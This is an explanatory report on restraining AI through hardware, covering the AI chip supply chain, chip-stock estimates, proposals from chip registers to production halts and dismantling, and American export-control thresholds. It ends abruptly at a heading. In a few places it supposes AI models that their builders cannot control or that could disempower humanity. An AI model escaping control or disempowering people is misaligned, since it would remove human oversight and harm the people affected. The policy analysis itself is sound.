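# Tracking or halting the production of AI chips as a way to restrain AI

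## AI chips and the supply chain that makes them

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Almost every advanced AI system runs on them, and very few firms can make them. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want governments to track every advanced AI chip from the factory onward, or to stop the production of new ones for years, to slow AI down or bring it under control. The potential effect of such a policy depends partly on how the industry makes the chips and how many already exist.

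### What an AI chip does

An AI chip performs thousands of multiplications and additions in parallel, whereas a laptop's main processor handles varied instructions a few at a time. This parallel design suits neural networks, the programs behind current AI. A neural network consists mostly of a huge set of numbers, called weights, and running it means repeatedly multiplying other numbers by them. The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a descendant of the chips that draw images in video games. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work, though policy writers often call any AI chip a "GPU".

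Training creates a model. The chips process a vast amount of text or other data and gradually adjust the network's weights to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same chips can do both. A large training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for months, while a single copy of the finished model runs on a small fraction of that number. Across all users, though, inference costs several times as much as training.

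In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation available. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Grok 4, a model released in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. At that speed, training Grok 4 would take one H100 about 16,000 years, or 100,000 of them about two months. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

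Developers have increased training compute largely by buying more and better chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth to more chips, 27% to better chips, and the rest to longer training runs.

Chips differ so much in power that a simple count is misleading, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, gives totals in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's sales tables put Nvidia's older A100 at about a third, and the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, at 0.15. The unit is based on nominal specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips*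 reports that over one recent year the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while compute in the ordinary sense grew 2.6-fold.

### From blueprint to data center

Nvidia, for example, designs the B200, a chip that first shipped in late 2024, but owns no factory. AMD works the same way. Google sets the architecture of its TPU and leaves the physical layout and the factory orders to the chip firm Broadcom, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Newcomers have made more headway in design than in any other step of the supply chain. Google and Amazon both went from having no AI chips of their own to large volumes in little more than a decade. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put Nvidia's share of data-center GPU design above 90%. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about two thirds of all AI computing capacity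 in use, with Google second and Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei further behind, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. These two shares measure slightly different markets.

Printing the circuits is far harder to take up. It requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to project patterns onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Each is about the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. ASML relies on the German firm Zeiss for the optics, and PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* says that probably no other company could produce them. EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Another company would presumably need less time now that the method is known to work, but none has yet made EUV machines commercially. Older lithography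 machines, which Chinese factories depend on, can also print fairly advanced chips, but much less efficiently.

The factories, or fabs, also belong mostly to one company. TSMC, whose plants are mainly in Taiwan, has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, and Samsung of South Korea has most of the rest. A modern fab costs 10 to 20 billion dollars or more. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) stresses that a manufacturer also needs the know-how to reach an economic yield, meaning a high enough share of chips that work. TSMC is now building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which will spread production across more countries without adding a competitor.

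The B200 does its arithmetic on two pieces of silicon called logic dies. Beside them sit stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which must deliver data fast enough to keep the dies busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 it accounted for 63% of chip designers' spending on components, compared with 13 or 14% for the logic dies.

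The next step is to join the dies and memory. TSMC's process, called CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows many more connections than ordinary packaging. Epoch AI describes a shortage of this packaging as the main bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, an established firm, was able to expand its capacity quickly, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

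Epoch AI found that the four largest American designers of AI chips bought over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The remaining dies went into phones, laptops and other products. Halting HBM production or CoWoS packaging would therefore affect almost only AI chips, while closing a leading fab would affect a much wider range of goods. Dies leave the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before.

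A finished B200 costs around $6,400 to produce and sells for perhaps $30,000 to $40,000. Most buyers get it in a rack of 72, which sells for about $3 million. The supply chain widens at this stage to include many server makers, among them Dell, Supermicro, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Foxconn and Quanta. They build servers in Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico, and a capable electronics firm can enter the business without a head start like ASML's or TSMC's. Carpinelli and colleagues call this segment much more difficult to trace than those before it, which is a problem for anyone who wants an unbroken record of where each chip is.

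The racks are installed in data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a large site needs as much power as a small city. The site Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. Building data centers takes land, money and a grid connection but no secret knowledge, so many firms and governments could do it if they had the chips.

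*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy the whole supply chain. The estimate comes from advocates of a halt, who describe their ideas as first drafts. The history of EUV makes it plausible for a newcomer that wants to match the leaders, but that history is weaker evidence about a newcomer that would settle for worse chips at a higher price.

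### How many chips there are

No authority counts AI chips, so the best totals are estimates. Epoch AI infers them from company accounts, prices and press reports, and they could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips. The total was also about 20 million in H100-equivalents, because weaker old chips and stronger new ones balanced out. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running, assuming that chips start operating three months after they are sold.

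Most of the existing stock of AI chips was made recently. Nvidia shipped about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and over 420,000 chips from the same family in the last quarter of 2023. Total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. If it grew at that rate in 2025, that year's production was about 14 million H100-equivalents, more than in all previous years combined. Growth in new supply has slowed, however. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

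Output has risen again in 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold this year, in line with the recent growth rate of compute, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. At that rate, delaying a production halt by a year would more than double the computing power that already exists when the halt begins. Customs records indicate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China.

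### Why hardware is easier to govern than software

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, Cambridge and other institutions, made what has become the classic case for governing AI through its hardware. They compared compute with the other ingredients of AI: data, algorithms (the methods and code) and skilled people. Only compute scored high on all four properties they thought a regulator would want: regulators can detect it, withhold it and count it, and few firms supply it.

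The largest sites are the easiest to detect. A site with tens of thousands of chips needs conspicuous buildings, cooling plant and power lines, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. More recent evidence partly supports this point. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Epoch AI is a private research group with no authority to inspect sites, which suggests that governments could find a good deal more. A few dozen chips in an office basement would be much harder to find.

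A chip's owner can withhold it by refusing to sell it or by unplugging it. A chip also has finite capacity, so one user's calculation displaces another's. Data and algorithms have neither property. Anyone who has downloaded a paper can easily pass on copies, even after the original is withdrawn. Sastry and colleagues note that the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Physical control can also fail, as the smuggling of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China has shown.

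The clearest advantage of targeting chips is that they can be measured. An inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas no one has a good measure of a researcher's talent or the value of an unpublished idea. Only a few companies supply each step from EUV lithography to packaging, though server assembly has more suppliers.

The same authors explain why a regulator might act on chips rather than wait for harmful uses of AI. Once a model has been trained, its weights can spread through theft or open release, and each copy runs on modest hardware that is very hard to find. Control over compute is therefore strongest before and during training. The authors sketch twelve possible measures, from an international chip registry to physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, but they prescribe none of them and disagreed considerably about which, if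 any, would be desirable.

### The comparison with uranium

Supporters of hardware controls often compare AI to nuclear energy, and Sastry and colleagues develop this comparison in an appendix. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the share of the fissile isotope, to a low level for power stations or a high one for bombs. In AI, fabs turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may be harmless or dangerous depending on its abilities. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders can monitor them. More closely, chips correspond to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and data centers to the enrichment plants.

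Nuclear controls are an attractive model for AI chips because states already use them. States keep accounts of nuclear material from mine to disposal, restrict exports and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They pay particular attention to enrichment capacity because it determines "breakout time", the shortest period in which a state could produce enough material for one weapon. The chip industry looks easier to supervise in one respect. Only one company makes EUV machines, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

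The comparison with nuclear controls is weak in other ways, several of which the paper itself lists. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors at a port can pick it up and inspectors can check a declaration against measurements, but chips emit no radiation to detect. Nuclear controls also took decades and several crises to build, and North Korea still got its weapons. The biggest difference is that bomb designs are of little use without fissile material, while anyone who has a copy of a model's weights immediately has the product of the whole training run.

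AI chips also have many more uses than highly enriched uranium, which has so few that a stockpile of it is some evidence of its owner's intentions. The same rack of B200s can run a chatbot, forecast the weather or train a model that its builders cannot control, and nothing about the hardware shows which. Tracking is harder still because any system would have to start by accounting for tens of millions of chips already sold, many of which have since been resold or rented out.

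Finally, existing chips help to produce better chips and more efficient AI. Engineers use them to run chip-design software, and AI developers use them for experiments that yield more efficient methods. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that AI development could become especially hard to control once AI systems automate parts of this research. There is no known minimum number of chips that a dangerous model requires, and chips still running after a production halt could help to reduce the number needed. Enriched uranium, by contrast, does not help anyone design a better centrifuge, and physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb.

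## The proposals, from a register of chips to a ban on making them

People who want to restrain AI through its chips have proposed at least five measures, ranging from a list of who owns each chip to the removal of the factories. Campaigners sometimes use the same word, "pause" or "moratorium", for several of them. Some of these measures would not slow the growth of the world's computing power.

### Five measures

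- A register of chips is a record of every AI chip, with its serial number, owner and location. It begins at the factory and follows each sale or move. Manufacturers may still make as many chips as they like.
- A production cap limits how many AI chips manufacturers may make in a year.
- A freeze on faster chips limits the performance of each chip and leaves the number alone. Nvidia could go on selling its current best model but could not bring out a better one.
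- A production halt stops the making of new AI chips altogether. Existing chips stay in use, so total computing power stops growing and then slowly shrinks as chips fail.
- Dismantling goes beyond a halt by also removing existing chips and the factories that could make more.

Manufacturers could get around a cap on the number of chips by making each chip more powerful, and around a freeze by building more factories and selling more of the permitted chip model. A cap on total H100-equivalents would address both problems.

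A rough calculation can compare the measures by the stock of AI chips each would leave at the end of 2028. It assumes that the world's stock grows from about 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents this year, which means output of about 30 million. If governments introduced only a register, and growth continued at 2.6-fold a year, the stock would reach about 340 million. A cap at this year's output would hold it to about 110 million, a 95% cut in output would hold it to 53 million, and a halt would leave it at 50 million. A freeze would leave more than 110 million, with the exact figure depending on how many new factories the industry built.

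A register of chips does not slow AI development by itself, but the stronger measures need one, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on chips that nobody has counted. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also argues that tracing without legal force amounts to voluntary disclosure.

### Data-center bans, training pauses and export controls

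Other policies affect chips without limiting how many the factories make. A pause on training restricts what people may do with their chips. Export controls restrict which countries may buy them, and a data-center moratorium restricts where anyone can install them.

Export controls can look like a chip register because both may use the same technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, supports the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on AI chips. The group cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024. A worldwide register could use the same checks, but the bill's supporters want to keep chips from rivals, and under it American companies could still buy as many as they wanted.

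The best-known data-center proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The bill would forbid anyone in the United States to build or upgrade an AI data center. The Senate text covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. The conditions include federal review of AI products before release, policies against job losses, no increase in consumers' electricity bills and a local right to reject new sites.

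The bill does not mention chip factories, but it might affect them considerably. Because it covers upgrades, American operators probably could not replace old chips with new ones. According to Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, it would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, including China. Most AI compute goes to the United States, so manufacturers would lose most of their market unless they could legally sell the chips elsewhere. At least at first, this would resemble a large production cut. Noor considers the bill highly unlikely to pass the Senate.

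ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), objects to this approach in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. It points out that companies such as OpenAI and Meta are openly trying to build superintelligence, and that new data centers are only a means of doing so. A ban on new data centers in one country would leave these companies the sites they already have. ControlAI instead wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, through agreements that bind each country only if others join.

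Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence as well. His office announced the bill with Representative Greg Casar on September 3, 2026, and the two unveiled it on September 23. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

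The superintelligence bill regulates AI systems and the people who build them. Its summary mentions export controls as one way to stop superintelligence abroad but contains no limit on chip production. Factories could keep making chips throughout the pause, and developers would have far more computing power when it ended than when it began.

### Early proposals, 2012 to 2023

The idea of slowing AI through chip factories is older than the current AI boom, and it began with a worry about brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay begun around 2012, Gwern asked whether governments could delay emulation by slowing Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold more transistors at lower cost. Emulating a brain would take enormous computing power, whereas AI designed from scratch might depend more on clever methods. Slower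 hardware would therefore make designed AI more likely to come first, which some people considered safer. Gwern examined only whether slowing hardware was feasible and did not argue that it was desirable.

That goal is almost the reverse of today's. The argument carried over because designed AI turned out to need enormous computing power too.

Gwern described two ways to stop Moore's law. If research ended, existing factories would become somewhat more efficient and prices would soon stop falling. A freeze on faster chips would have roughly the same effect. If someone destroyed the factories, knowing how to make chips would be of little use, because engineers could make them only in small, expensive batches. Even then, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Gwern attributed this to economies of scale so large that regulation could not scatter the industry into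 small workshops, and concluded that states, but not terrorists, could control the factories.

The essay's evidence comes mostly from accidents. In December 2010 the voltage dipped for less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba memory factory in Japan. The plant needed two days to recover, and world production of flash memory fell by 7.5% for the quarter. In 2011 floods in Thailand hit a center of hard-drive manufacturing. Drive prices had been halving every year, and Gwern estimated that the floods set this trend back by two years. Allowing for that delay, Gwern expected a dollar to buy about 79 gigabytes of storage by August 2014, but it bought only 33. This suggests that an industry does not always catch up after a disruption. The floods may not explain the whole shortfall, though, because hard-drive makers had also merged until only three remained, which would have weakened competition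 anyway.

*What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post from about 2022, brought the idea closer to present-day AI. Its author wondered what would happen if, for a few years, GPU production fell by 95% or GPUs stopped getting faster. The first option amounts to a very tight production cap. The author imagined that the heads of TSMC, Nvidia and AMD might choose this voluntarily, and hoped it would gain a few months or a year, but doubted it would have any effect if AI companies spent much more on researchers than on hardware. One reader replied that this would ask Nvidia to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that broke ranks would profit hugely. That is a good argument against voluntary restraint, and nearly all later proposals rely on governments.

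In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered this far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that making superhuman AI safe could take at least 30 years, half as long as AI itself had taken to develop.

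The article's demand to "Track all GPUs sold" was an early call for a chip register. Yudkowsky wanted the register to support a much broader ban. Governments would shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, set a limit on training compute, and lower it over the years as methods improved. The article allowed no exceptions, even for militaries, and accepted a risk of war with countries that built clusters anyway. It did not ask for an end to chip production, but shutting down existing clusters would remove computing power that a production halt would leave in use.

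*Bring "Ban faster SIMD semiconductors" into the Overton window*, a post apparently from the same year, proposed a freeze on the speed of SIMD chips. SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") processors, such as GPUs, carry out one operation on many numbers at once. The post compared AI to the atomic bomb. Research took less than 10% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and producing fissile material was the hard part. It argued that regulators might persuade 99% of AI researchers to behave responsibly, but the remaining 1% could still cause a disaster. Chip production is easier to control because it needs hundreds of thousands of people, and governments can seize their assets if they disobey. The post gave no speed limit or end date, since its author mainly wanted regulators to have the option in mind when they decided to act.

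### Tracking chips to limit training

From 2024 on, the more detailed plans mostly combined a register with limits on training. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed a worldwide pause on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can make them safe and keep them under democratic control. One of its tests for "more powerful" was a training run above 10^25 FLOP. It included GPU tracking among many ways to check for forbidden runs, alongside whistleblowers, energy monitoring and factory inspections. Because PauseAI expected that people would eventually be able to train dangerous models on consumer hardware, it suggested considering limits on chip improvements as a long-term policy, which amounts to a freeze.

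Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for PauseAI, developed this into a "pause button" in September 2025. Every factory that makes high-performance AI chips would report its output, specifications and sales to an international body, and a second set of records would track each chip after that. They also proposed a cap on world production. Countries would divide the total among their manufacturers, which would need licenses to produce above a set level. Inspectors would compare the records of each batch of wafers with factory output and shipments. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its license or its access to lithography machines and design software.

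As models for the cap, the paper cites OPEC's coordination of oil output, a 1933 American law that paid farmers to grow less, and the Drug Enforcement Administration's quotas for controlled substances, which are based on projected legitimate use. Officials can estimate how much of a painkiller hospitals will need, but there is no agreed figure for how much computing power the world legitimately needs, and the paper does not suggest how many chips the cap should allow. Under the proposal, governments could adjust the cap according to risk, demand and existing stockpiles.

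In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes preventing AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and developing powerful but controllable tools instead. The essay calls for careful accounting of computation and hard caps on how much anyone may use to train or run a model, with security features in the chips to help enforce the caps. Manufacturers could continue to produce chips, since the caps apply to their use. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, also mainly through rules on AI development.

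*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is the most complete draft of a treaty. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those above 10^22. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the upper limit. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward and move existing ones to monitored sites. Chip production would continue. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let developers achieve more within the same limits.

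Scher and colleagues say their plan would prevent people from building some useful AI, end America's lead in the field, cause losses for industry and investors, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they believe developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. Their plan keeps today's AI services available, which a steady supply of chips would make easier. The plan also depends on inspectors being able to tell how people use tens of millions of chips.

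### Stopping production outright

Some writers doubt that inspectors could do this and want to stop chip production instead. In *We need a hardware moratorium now* (February 2026), the technology executive Knaan Harpaz proposes a full halt to the production and sale of new AI chips meant for training clusters in data centers. Governments would enforce it through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with chip factories. Existing chips would continue to serve current users. Harpaz considers limits on training impossible to verify because data centers are easy to hide, and would target chip factories because they are hard to hide.

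The main argument is that safety work at the leading companies can delay the danger only briefly, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon catch up with the best closed ones. Knaan Harpaz cites two Epoch AI estimates of the gap, one of about three months and another, based on training compute, of about 15 months. Even if a leading company made its newest model perfectly safe, screened its customers and prevented every misuse, someone would release an open model with the same abilities within a year or two at most. Users could strip out its safety training, and nobody could recall the copies. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same result. Knaan Harpaz concludes that governments must limit the hardware needed to train such models.

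The argument is persuasive against safety plans that depend on keeping a model behind a company's own controls, but it gives less support to a production halt. If the best closed models are already dangerous when the halt begins, open developers may still catch up with them on existing chips, especially as training methods improve. A halt would be more useful if only models far more capable than current ones are dangerous, and training them would require much more compute. Knaan Harpaz acknowledges that existing hardware might be enough for dangerous training runs, but still thinks it is worth stopping the supply from growing.

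David Krueger, an AI professor who founded a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, would also remove existing hardware. In April 2026 he proposed to "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain", from the factories to the chips in data centers. Governments would compensate the companies they closed and buy back unregistered chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also have to watch people who had worked in the industry, in case some started again in secret. Krueger's op-ed *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can* names TSMC and ASML as the critical points and calls for international agreements in 2026.

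Krueger sees collecting existing AI chips as a way to avoid mass surveillance. If dangerous AI becomes steadily cheaper to build, governments may feel forced to monitor everyone who owns a computer, or they may bomb data centers in a panic after a sudden disaster. They would have much less to monitor if the chips were gone. Krueger also believes that the great majority of AI chips sit in data centers that are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Knaan Harpaz believes data centers are easy to hide. This disagreement largely explains why Krueger would collect existing chips and Harpaz would leave them in place.

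### How long the measures would last

Few of the proposals specify a number of years.

| Proposal | Date | Measure | Length | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | from about 2012 | Freeze or dismantling, as a question of feasibility | None given | None given |
| *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?* | about 2022 | 95% production cut, or freeze | "A few years" | None given |
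| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | Register, with a ban on large training runs and clusters | No term; safety may take 30 years or more | Safe superhuman AI |
| *Bring "Ban faster SIMD semiconductors" into the Overton window* | about 2023 | Freeze | None given | None given |
| PauseAI | October 2024 | Chip tracking for a training pause; perhaps a later freeze | None given | Safety and democratic control |
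| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Rules on AI development | 20 years | End of the term |
| Aguirre | March 2025 | Caps on compute used | None given | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | September 2025 | Register and production cap | "Temporarily" | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Register, with training and research limits | "Potentially decades" | Ability to develop superintelligence safely |
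| Knaan Harpaz | February 2026 | Production halt | None given | A defensible case that resuming is safe |
| Krueger | April 2026 | Dismantling | None given | None given |

None of these proposals calls for a halt of about ten years, though two related claims that mention a decade are easy to mistake for such a call. *If Anyone Builds It* says another country would need a decade to copy the supply chain. Krueger writes of reversing a decade of progress in AI hardware, which describes how much technology to give up. A ten-year halt would be longer than the "few years" of the 2022 post and shorter than the periods that Yudkowsky, *A Narrow Path* and the MIRI authors envisage.

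Most of the other authors would end the halt when a condition is met rather than on a set date, because no one knows how long the safety research would take. Knaan Harpaz admits to being far more confident about the need to stop than about when to resume.

### The argument in five premises

The case for halting production has much the same structure whoever makes it. It rests on five premises.

1. A rule can single out AI chips. If Anyone Builds It describes AI chips as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than ordinary processors, and as designed for data centers, so that controls would have few side effects. The SIMD post concedes that similar chips also run video games and mine cryptocurrency.
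2. Governments can watch the production of these chips, or stop it. If Anyone Builds It calls stopping it "simple", and Krueger thinks it would be easy if governments wanted to. Both are talking about the practical task, and Krueger expects the United States to be the main political obstacle.
3. Stopping production would slow AI. This is true only if progress depends on new chips. It would fail to the extent that developers can make up the difference with existing chips or better methods.
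4. Nobody else could replace the missing supply. Gwern's point about economies of scale supports this, as does the long history of EUV lithography, at least for the most advanced chips.
5. The delay would be worth its cost. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Someone who considers the danger remote, or who expects people to waste the extra time, could accept the other four premises and still oppose a halt.

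The weaker measures depend on fewer of this argument's assumptions. A register requires only that governments can identify and track AI chips, and it could help against smuggling even if a halt would never work. A freeze works only if better chips matter for AI progress, since companies could still buy more of the old ones. A halt assumes that existing chips are too few for dangerous AI. Dismantling depends less on that assumption, but someone would have to find the chips.

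If each of the first four premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only about a 41% chance that all four were true. But requiring all four to be true is too strict a test for a policy that could partly succeed. A halt that missed a tenth of new production would still keep most new chips off the market, and a rival factory that made slow, expensive chips would replace only part of the supply.

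## Deciding which chips the rule covers

Every measure, from a register to a production halt, needs a test that separates AI chips from other chips. The test has to use a chip's specifications, because neither the manufacturer nor a customs officer can know what the buyer will run on it. The United States has used such a test in its export controls since 2022, and proposals for international agreements borrow from it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, adopts the American criteria and leaves a fuller definition to later work.

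### Measuring a chip

The main American measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the office that runs American export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

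MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives it a similar score at either length. The formula uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, excluding the gains some chips make by skipping zeros.

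Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022, performs about 330 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 5,280, a third of the H100's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the same ratio, equating 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s.

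TPP covers only arithmetic, so a rule may need other measures as well:

- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimeters. The H100's is about 19.5. A density limit stops manufacturers from replacing one large chip with several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit.
- Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that higher bandwidth makes it possible to train larger models and use chips more efficiently.
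- Interconnect speed is the rate at which chips exchange data with each other, which matters when a model is spread over many of them. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbors. An RTX 4090 has only the ordinary slot in a desktop computer, at about 64.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is either present or absent, and the company that packages the chip can hardly fail to notice it.

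### The American thresholds

The strictest American category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. Above that level, such chips are still controlled, but exporters can use exceptions to the usual license requirement.

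These limits date from October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, changed the list of countries for which exporters need a license but still identifies chips by the same control list entry.

The H100 reaches more than three times the main limit. The RTX 4090 also exceeds it, by 10%, even though people buy it to play games. The table gives approximate figures for these chips and several harder cases, based on manufacturers' specifications.

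| Chip | Main use | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | AI | 15,840 | 80 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H20 | AI, for China | 2,370 | 96 | 4,000 | Yes |
| V100 (2017) | AI and science | 2,000 | 32 | 900 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,700 | 32 | 1,790 | No |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,280 | 24 | 1,010 | No |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | Gaming | 2,400 | 16 | 576 | No |
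| Apple M4 Max | Laptops | Under 1,000 | Up to 128 | 546 | No |

### Hard cases

A PlayStation 5 Pro matches an H20 on TPP, but the H20 is far more useful for AI because it has six times the memory and seven times the bandwidth. Under the American thresholds, the ranking is reversed. The console's chip is small enough for its performance density to exceed 5.92, and it avoids the stricter of the two controlled categories only because Sony doesn't market it for data centers. The H20 falls just outside both categories.

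Consoles can also be pooled. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer from more than 1,700 PlayStation 3s.

A rule based on memory size could cover some laptop chips. Apple's M4 Max has up to 128 gigabytes of memory shared between its processor and graphics, more than an H100 has, so it can hold quite a large model, though it would be very slow at training one. A limit on bandwidth or TPP would not cover it.

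Scientific supercomputers are harder to classify. Japan's Fugaku has no GPUs, and each of its roughly 159,000 processors has a TPP of only about 216, but together they equal about 2,200 H100s. El Capitan, which the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons, runs on AMD chips about as fast as the H100. No specification will separate El Capitan's chips from AI chips, because they are AI chips used for other work. The definitions in Article II of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cover "every supercomputer", though operators could continue non-AI work under monitoring.

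A chip made for inference does the same multiplications as one made for training, so TPP can't be used to tell them apart. An inference chip may also lack HBM. Skymizer's HTX-301, an inference accelerator, uses ordinary memory, so a rule that relied on HBM would miss it. The chip is made on a 28-nanometer process, a manufacturing technology about 15 years old, but one card with eight of these chips can hold DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights.

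Buyers can also get around a limit on individual chips by buying old ones in bulk. The V100 falls below both American categories, yet eight of them match the rated performance of one H100. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020. However, eight V100s draw more than three times as much power as one H100, and the buyer has to link more machines.

### Nvidia's chips for China

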